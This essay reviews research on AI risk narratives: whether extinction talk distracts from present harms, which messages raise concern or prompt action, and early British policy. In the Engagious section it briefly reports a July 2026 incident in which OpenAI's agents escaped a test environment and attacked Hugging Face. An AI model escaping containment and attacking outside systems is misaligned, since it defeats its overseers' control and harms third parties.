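One result in the table supports the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted p-value is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the finding is less firm than it looks from the unadjusted value.

The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At a threshold of 0.05, each test of an effect that doesn't exist has a 5% chance of a false positive. If none of the 69 effects existed, the tests would still produce about three "significant" results on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or about 97%. Their outcomes overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is still far too high to trust a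 single small p-value picked from the set. Adjusted p-values account for the number of tests by requiring stronger evidence from each one.

Critics could fairly reply that distraction was the main question, so its test arguably should not be corrected for the other tests. The difference between p-values of 0.051 and 0.049 is also meaningless. And the correction makes effects harder to detect, which is a particular problem when trying to rule out a harmful one. The stronger reason to doubt the Study 2 result is that Hoes and Gilardi did not find the effect when they tested for it again in Study 3.

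Study 3 also shows how large a distraction effect could have gone undetected. Its estimate of 0.11 had a p-value of 0.45, which puts it about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.146, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

So Study 3 is evidence against a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. If the standard deviation of the answers was about 2.5 points, which is plausible, the largest fall inside the interval has an effect size of 0.07, well below the usual threshold for a small effect.

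However, the Study 2 estimate lies well outside that interval. If the two studies were about equally precise, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so something else may have made them differ. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all the statements. A simple average of the two estimates is about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05. The experiments therefore rule out a large distraction but not a small one, at least on this measure.

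The article's title is therefore slightly too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

### What five headlines can't show

Participants read the headlines once and then answered questions, so the experiments can't show how years of warnings would affect people. Earlier exposure is a problem here too, because people in every group had been hearing about extinction for most of a year by February 2024.

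The participants came from Prolific, a paid survey site. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for ideology and gender, but people who answer online surveys may know more about AI than the rest of the public. The answers also reflect opinion only in the first half of 2024. A headline with a few lines of text gives readers little chance to become absorbed in a plot or attached to a character, so the experiments are better evidence about news alerts than about films or long magazine articles.

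The choice of control group also matters. The people who read about extinction read five more headlines than the control group, and these didn't replace any headlines about bias. The effects in the table therefore mainly show whether adding talk of extinction lowers concern. In a newspaper, an editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about faulty benefit software. Measuring the effect of that substitution would require comparing people who read the extinction headlines with people who read the headlines about present harms.

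Ratings also let people express high concern about every problem without choosing between them. Someone can give bias a nine both before and after reading about rogue AI, yet change which problem they would ask a politician to deal with first. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Asking people to divide a fixed sum of money between the two problems would have tested the critics' fear more directly.

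The University of Zurich experiments therefore count against only one version of the hypothesis, though critics often seem to mean that version when they talk about misleading the public. Gilardi himself takes the other versions seriously. In an October 2024 article, summarised by the Hertie School in Berlin, he and four co-authors warned that dominant narratives about AI can skew policy agendas and research priorities, often at the expense of marginalised people and less publicised concerns.

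### How much of the news is about extinction?

If stories about extinction were crowding out other AI news, they should make up a large share of the coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find 16,312 articles that reported some negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories, with more than one category allowed per article.

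| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material and violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

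Only about one article in fourteen mentioned an existential risk, even though the period includes the spring of 2023, when the warnings were most prominent. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, at 9%.

These figures are rough. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. The model's sorting was also mediocre, scoring 0.60 out of 1, so they reported only categories in which it found at least 70% of the examples human coders had marked. If it missed 30% of the existential-risk articles and wrongly added none, their true share would be about 10%. The researchers also put instructions for making chemical or biological weapons under content safety, although such misuse is part of many existential-risk narratives. But even if every article in that category were about such weapons, the combined share would be less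 than 16%.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, sorts 12,385 articles from six countries over the same months into a different set of categories. Its data overlap with the first analysis's data, so it isn't independent confirmation, but the sorting was much more accurate, with a score of 0.90. The category for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which includes extinction, appeared in 20% of American articles. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37%, and deliberate misuse in 31%.

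That 20% combines very different stories. In right-leaning American outlets, they were mostly warnings that AI could wipe out humanity or slip from human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. Right-leaning outlets also reported more on discrimination, in 36% of their articles against 25% for left-leaning ones, the opposite of what one would expect if extinction crowded out discrimination. But they often meant something different by discrimination, such as chatbots biased against conservatives or Google's Gemini depicting America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and about police arresting a pregnant woman after a false facial recognition match.

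Talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms even if it makes up a small share of coverage. Without the warnings about extinction, editors might have published even more about present harms, and a count of stories gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. A month-by-month record of both kinds of story, before and after the spring of 2023, would help test this.

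*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a partial baseline for the period before ChatGPT. It analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. The newspapers wrote more about everyday uses and current effects of AI than about speculative futures. Their coverage of AI peaked in 2019 and declined before surging in 2023.

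That surge makes changes in a topic's share of AI coverage hard to interpret, because the space for news about AI is not fixed. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 300 the next year, 210 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 80% to 70%, but the number of articles about them has more than doubled. In that case, the extra AI articles displaced news about other subjects.

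In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to extract the morals, or lessons, of 8,924 articles about AI from twelve news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals that most distinguished North American coverage included scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias. The last three sound more like complaints about companies than fears of a rogue machine, but Piper and Pearman grouped all warnings together, so their results can't show how many were of each kind. They also found that much of the difference between regions arose because North American news is more negative in general. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of those about other subjects.

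### Did funding and public interest move away from present harms?

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, complained that people kept asserting or denying the distraction hypothesis without looking for evidence. He says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He looked at new policies, internet searches, Twitter followers, charitable grants and the history of environmentalism. He found little sign of distraction, except perhaps in the agenda of the Bletchley summit.

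He used Google search data going back to January 2022. He estimated how interest in existential risk was related to interest in 14 topics, organisations and people associated with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the relationship from zero. Interest in the linguist Emily Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk. Interest in copyright and in "AI ethics" fell by 0.3 and 0.1 standard deviations, respectively, for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk. But people searched for both subjects more after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before.

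Grunewald's method assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search at once, which he admits is unrealistic. Searches for people are also hard to interpret. Bender became widely known partly for attacking talk of extinction, so some people who searched for her may have been following the quarrel rather than learning about biased software. The same problem applies to Twitter, where several critics gained followers faster during and after the wave of warnings.

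The grants are better evidence, because money spent on one organisation can't go to another. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the most prominent warnings, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR, which rejects the extinction story in its research philosophy, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

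This is good evidence that the warnings didn't immediately deprive these groups of money. It is weaker evidence about later years, since foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and it doesn't cover the company and British government budgets that worried Lazar and Nelson. The philanthropies may also have given more because the talk of extinction alarmed them, which would be the opposite of distraction.

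In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the distraction argument, relying partly on Grunewald's evidence. They break it into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each supposed effect, the researchers ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

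Some critics claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but Swoboda and colleagues conclude that this argument is "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and some of the new money could pay for work on present harms. Executives' influence on policy need not depend on talk of extinction either, since executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing dangers down.

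Their reasoning is mostly sound, but it does more to expose missing evidence than to show that no distraction occurred. Several of their points are alternative explanations that nobody has tested either. One team member, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has an interest in the answer.

### Do worries about AI compete or add up?

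People who fear extinction often reply that one worry about AI usually adds to others, just as a driver who hears that a car's brakes might fail doesn't normally become less worried about its airbags. Most of the estimates from Hoes and Gilardi fit this reply, although few of the increases in concern were large enough to be certain.

People who make this argument accept that there are exceptions. Anyone with a fixed budget must still choose what to fund, and in politics a long list of concerns can backfire if opponents attack the weakest item and ignore the rest. The remedies can also differ. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or abusive material from training data, which might reduce present harms but do little about extinction. Some people who fear extinction add that work to prevent it also helps with everyday harms, but mainly not the other way around. They argue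 that halting the development of more powerful systems would also prevent the everyday harms those systems might do, whereas a company could fix a biased product and keep building something dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, used to think that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. He welcomed the results of Hoes and Gilardi and said that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, after seeing campaigners on existential risk and on present harms benefit from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. His admission carries some weight because he still rejects the extinction story.

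In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) nevertheless argue that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of the harms AI does now. They want attention to shift from the worst possible outcome to how people build AI into society. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, describes the question as contested. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects of existential-risk talk on funding, expertise and regulation unresolved.

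Better data could narrow this disagreement but not end it. Grunewald suspects that people disagree about distraction because they disagree about how large the risks are. Someone who thinks extinction has almost no chance of happening will consider any time spent on it wasted, even if present harms get as much attention as before, while someone who puts the risk at one in ten will think the warnings should divert some time and money.

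## Which accounts of AI risk raise concern, and which lead people to act?

Campaigners who fear extinction and those who fight present harms disagree about a lot, but both have to make people worry about AI and then get them to act, for example by signing a petition or going to a meeting. Researchers know a fair amount about worry, but the evidence on action is thinner, and much of it comes from organisations that want the public to act.

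### One victim or a statistic

Campaigners against faulty AI often rely on the identifiable-victim effect, the tendency to respond more strongly to one described person than to statistics about many. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system wrongly identified him. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) calls his arrest a rallying point for activists, who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But his arrest can't have led to San Francisco's ban, which the city passed in May 2019, eight months earlier.

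For her honours thesis, Tabi Ward tested whether a story about a single victim raises concern about AI risks more than one based on statistics. Her team summarised the results in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Half the stories described one victim, and the other half gave statistics on the size of the problem. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, which the team edited for consistency. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

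All the stories raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more (p = 0.016, 95% interval about 0.01 to 0.11). That is equivalent to six in every 100 readers moving up by one point while the rest did not change. If the standard deviation was about one point, the effect size would be 0.06, less than a third of what researchers usually call small.

The team then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Participants had rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, so the analysis multiplied two estimates: how much a single victim increased vividness, and how much concern rose with vividness when the type of story stayed the same. The team coded single-victim stories as 1 and statistical ones as 2, which is why the published figures are negative:

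total effect (−0.06) = effect through vividness (−0.04) + remaining effect (−0.02)

A second possible step, a feeling of control over the risk, contributed almost nothing. The remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the advantage of a single victim. "Fully" is too strong, because the remaining effect has a standard error of 0.03 and could be as large as the total effect. As in the *Robot and Frank* experiment, random assignment supports only the first step.

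Extinction has no victims yet, which should put it at a disadvantage. But the most compelling story in Ward's study described someone poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. A writer can apparently invent a victim for a danger that has not happened. (Nerve gas is also a gruesome way to die, so the subject may have mattered more than the victim.)

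### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligence that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports whether the audience's opinions changed.

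About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event. For the main question, respondents estimated their p(doom), assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so a few changed answers could move the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

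The people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. They also became more confident in their answers. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed without the talk. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and those who disliked the event may not have stayed for the second survey. Soares, the speaker, is also an author of the paper. The audience was unusual too, since its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023.

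Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people refuse to think about extinction. Newcomers who had chosen to come listened when they had an hour and a chance to raise objections, and many became more worried. Kestin and Soares did not measure whether anyone did anything about the risk afterwards, though a sign-up sheet would have helped them do so.

### Putting people in their own story

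In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make distant risks feel personal by having participants write stories about themselves. Participants filled in a form about their lives. Software based on language models then made up the start of an event, predicted how it would affect that person, and arranged the consequences into a plot. The participant continued the story, and whenever they paused, the software suggested a few more words, which they could accept or ignore.

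The University of Michigan team tested this in two preregistered experiments on subjects other than AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 people, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the American government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily routine. One comparison group read a story by an expert, and another used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so they are comparable with d.

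| Subject and outcome | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both experiments made the risks feel closer by about the same amount, but support for policy rose much more in the satellite experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this, because satellite security divides Americans less than science funding does. They also replaced two policy questions with seven, so better measurement may explain some of the difference. Effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject, as they had been at Harvard.

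The analysis also offers a small correction to the theory that stories persuade by absorbing their audience. Feeling that the risk was close to their own lives accounted for most of the indirect effect on participants' attitudes, and absorption added little by itself. (As in Ward's study, nobody randomly assigned the intermediate step.)

People can easily imagine a cancelled appointment or a navigation app that stops working, because they would still be there to deal with it. They could write similar stories about losing a job to AI. A personal story about extinction would be harder to write because the narrator dies at the end, although a story set in the months before a catastrophe might work well enough.

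### Which messages do people pick?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely cited evidence that extinction is a poor campaign message. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans to test three messages about AI on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs did best on average, children also did very well, and existential risk came last.

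They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw 15 screens with four of the 18 messages on each, and picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,543 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

Suppose people chose one message as best 600 times and as worst 1,300 times. Its score would be −700 ÷ 3,543, or about −0.20. A message that people always chose as best would score 1, and one they always chose as worst would score −1.

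The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything very important. But every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of messages shown equally often must average zero. The weakest of the 18 messages would therefore get a negative score even if all of them made people eager to act, and the strongest would get a positive score even if none had any effect. To find out whether a message works better than no message, researchers need a group that reads none and a question that both groups answer.

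MaxDiff also measures which texts people prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they describe the task as choosing the most compelling message. Their focus groups suggest that a compelling message doesn't always lead people to act. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a reason for political action, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to attend a town hall meeting.

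Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can also distort the average. A first-person message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt reality lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Existential risk did badly with nearly every group, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They have a strategy to promote, and Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey. But they also consider existential risk real and say that warnings about it moved them to act, so they would probably have welcomed evidence that such warnings work on everyone else.

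### The Social Change Lab trial

A trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, the trial was preregistered and extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

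| Theme | Trippenbach and colleagues, American adults | Social Change Lab, British adults |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | first of six | 58 |
| Children | near the top | not tested |
| Relationships | not tested separately | 38 |
| Extinction | last of six | 14 |

Both studies found that some themes work better than extinction, and their different methods make that finding more credible. The results are less consistent on which themes to use instead. The American study did not test the theme that did best in Britain, and jobs did much worse in Britain than the American ranking would suggest.

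When the best theme scores exactly 100, the researchers have probably rescaled the results relative to that theme. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Rescaling can also make a small difference look huge. If environmental damage raised willingness by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and extinction raised it by 0.07, the scores could be 100 and 14, although most people in the two groups would have given similar answers.

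The researchers also invited participants to sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did. Signing a petition is a better measure than a stated intention, but the post gives only one figure for the whole sample, when the difference between groups would be more useful. Social Change Lab planned eight groups in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If it kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about six percentage points. If environmental damage produced only slightly more signatures than extinction, the trial would not have detected the difference.

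The proposal's stated purpose was to help AI safety campaigners close a "mobilization gap" between passive concern and participation. Social Change Lab also works on climate activism, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. That might make a sceptic question why an environmental theme came first, though random assignment and preregistration make such a result hard to arrange.

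### Current problems first

Engagious, an American research firm, tested scripts on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that a script start with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then move to emerging problems, future catastrophe and finally regulation.

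The first version of the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks now seemed plausible.

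This is a useful hint about what makes a warning believable, and it fits Coldicutt's suspicion of powerful men who say extraordinary things. But the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood. The firm also already believed that current problems should come first, and it doesn't report trying the opposite order. So the tests show that a script in this order can work, but not that this order works better than another.

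The document does not name a client or give the number of participants. Its description of a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" suggests the work was meant to help supporters of regulation. Engagious also tested a script from the other side, which promised great advances in health, food and energy, but judged its arguments weak. A better-written script might have done more to weaken support for guardrails.

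In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government tests for AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way for companies to switch a system off in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people of the risk of extinction to win support for these rules.

### Petitions, marches and data centres

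People's behaviour outside surveys seems to support the critics of extinction messages. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data centre and, the post says, ended the project. More than 800 American community groups are organising against data centres.

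The comparison is striking but unfair. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas attending a march may take a day and a train fare. The people in Pennsylvania objected to a building near their homes, and their local authority had the power to refuse it. Many data centre protesters object to noise, water use or electricity bills, and would probably object to a factory that caused the same problems. A fairer test would compare a march about extinction with a march about biased hiring software, though neither would be likely to draw a huge crowd.

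Fear of mass death has not always kept people from protesting. In June 1982, perhaps a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race, which is a more encouraging example than the London march.

### Should campaigns lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons not to open with the risk of extinction. People reminded of their own death tend to become defensive and hold on to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI improves itself ever faster feels unrealistic to them. And they remember and care about information that relates to their own lives, but nobody has experienced a machine takeover.

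The peace movement is a problem for the argument about death, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly recognise. They discuss *The Day After* and reply that nuclear war was concrete to people in 1983, who knew about Hiroshima and many of whom had lived through the Second World War. This is a reasonable defence of the argument about personal relevance, but it also implies that people will face a message about mass death if the danger seems real enough. The audience in the second Engagious round reacted in much the same way once it had a real incident to think about.

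The LessWrong post also argues that stories about extinction leave listeners feeling powerless because they offer no survivor to root for, no community to protect, and so no role for the listener to play. Its author wants campaigns to build public pressure on nearer harms, but doesn't ask researchers to stop working on catastrophic risk. The author hopes the resulting rules on testing, incident reporting and oversight will also help with the larger danger, but calls this overlap the least proven part of the case.

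Present harms can sound abstract too. An activist quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants people to see AI as something that affects their material lives, "not as this abstract tech thing over there". A story about statistical bias in a risk score may therefore be no more effective than one about superintelligence.

Supporters of leading with extinction doubt that people who join for one reason will work for another. Some at PauseAI once hoped that recruits worried about jobs would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral argument. At least one of them now thinks the strategy is a mistake. One reason to agree is that a worker who fears unemployment might be satisfied with retraining or a generous payment, neither of which would slow the development of superintelligence.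 These recruits could leave just when the campaign reached its main demand.

A campaigner who believes that AI may kill everyone, but talks about deepfakes because focus groups preferred them, also risks losing people's trust when they find out. This concern about honesty applies less to Engagious's sequence, which eventually raises catastrophe, or to campaigners who sincerely worry about both deepfakes and extinction.

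A movement can also choose the wrong message by comparing average effects. Suppose one message makes 30% of people slightly more sympathetic, while another has no effect on 99.9% of people and turns the other 0.1% into dedicated volunteers. The first would score higher in a MaxDiff test, but in a country with 50 million adults the second would produce 50,000 volunteers, compared with the 300 people who marched in London. No published test shows that extinction messages have this effect, but the AI safety movement consists largely of people who responded to them.

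Campaigners may also need different messages for different audiences. The LessWrong post credits ControlAI, a small British group, with using catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. A legislator can spend an hour on the argument, as the Harvard audience did, and knows what to do if it is convincing. Someone who sees the same claim on a leaflet has neither that time nor a clear way to act. For a campaign that wants the support of large numbers of ordinary people, the evidence favours starting with a concrete, nearby harm. There is much weaker evidence on whether those people will go on to consider the rest of the argument. Some never will, because they worry about present harms and think the argument that AI could cause extinction is wrong.

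### Why concern may not become action

People who believe in a danger don't necessarily worry about it. *Effective AI Outreach* cites an earlier American survey in which 22% of adults thought AI-caused extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years, yet an estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. This is not necessarily irrational, since 50 years is a long time and people have more immediate concerns, such as paying rent.

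Political scientists use a simple formula to explain why people bother to vote, and it also helps here. A person has reason to act if

p × B + D > C

where B is how much they care about the outcome, p is the chance that their own action makes the difference, D is whatever they get from taking part, such as company or pride, and C is the cost in time and effort. A frightening story increases B. If someone thinks that a letter to their representative has no chance of affecting superintelligence, p is zero, and doubling B changes nothing.

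Research on climate activism suggests that the other terms matter too. Danielle Goldwert, who led a study described by Stanford University (2026), says that people join collective action when they feel "that it will matter" and that they will benefit personally, which are roughly p and D. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) lists several barriers to acting, including the belief that one's actions have no effect, which the residents of the Pennsylvania town had less reason to hold.

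*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that changing people's minds differs from getting them to act. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots tried to persuade people to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare in conversations lasting about seven minutes. Participants could then sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. In the first experiment, people the chatbots had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

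The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few versions, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But the 15 versions in the first experiment were enough to show a correlation of 0.87 between how much people said they had learned and how far their attitudes moved.

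In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for producing signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues relate this to the distinction between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets sympathisers to act.

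The participants were paid to talk to the chatbot, and signing takes little effort, so the results may not apply to joining a march in February. They do suggest why a message test can mislead. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which text was most compelling, which is closer to asking about persuasion, but drew conclusions about mobilisation.

In the Social Change Lab trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may help explain why accounts of extinction did badly, since it is easier to be angry with a company than with a possible future machine. But people who are ready to act may also be the ones who get angry. *Engaging through enraging* notes that anger about climate change is correlated with action, but that there is limited evidence that it causes action. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* compared 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans. The interventions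 that increased advocacy most produced both negative feelings, such as anger or guilt, and positive ones, such as hope or pride.

Anger can also lead to the wrong kind of action. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports on a study of 24,785 Change.org petitions, which found that moral outrage helped petitions spread but did not always get people to sign them. A campaign that judged its messages by shares would conclude that outrage had worked, even if few people signed. People who already fear extinction may not need another alarming message. They may need to know when and where they can take part, and why it would make a difference.

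## Have these stories changed what governments attend to?

Governments choose the names of their summits, institutes and laws with some care, so the names roughly show which story about AI is in favour. In 2023 the main word was "safety". By 2025 it was "opportunity", with "security" used for the remaining dangers, and since September 2026 the American government has officially called the whole technology "Super Intelligence". Budgets and laws are better evidence of what officials attended to, because a minister can change a name without moving any money or staff. Neither budgets nor laws, however, show that a story was the reason.

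### From the pause letter to Bletchley

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories combined both kinds of danger, asking whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, take over all their jobs and perhaps replace them altogether. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. No large laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks that spring, but over privacy.

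On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, and a minister could quote it without committing to a policy.

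The British government changed its plans over the same months. The dates come from *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords communications and digital committee. On 29 March 2023 ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, meant largely to build up British capabilities. On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. In July the government disbanded its AI Council, which had promoted the growth and use of AI since 2019. In September it renamed the taskforce after "frontier AI", meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, and disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, whose purpose was to test other developers' AI for danger, while the taskforce's original work on British-built AI and public services stayed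 in the ministry.

The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November was calmer about AI risk than its critics remember. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then at the Washington think tank, describes four topics: misuse, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities; rogue AI; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, such as bias and lost jobs. Only the last covered present harms. On rogue AI, Frank reports that the delegates considered existing systems fairly easy to control and not an existential risk. In their declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models and also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy.

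Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. Besides threats made with deepfake photographs, she described an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. She wanted "safety" to cover the whole range of harms. Her government announced its own AI safety institute that week.

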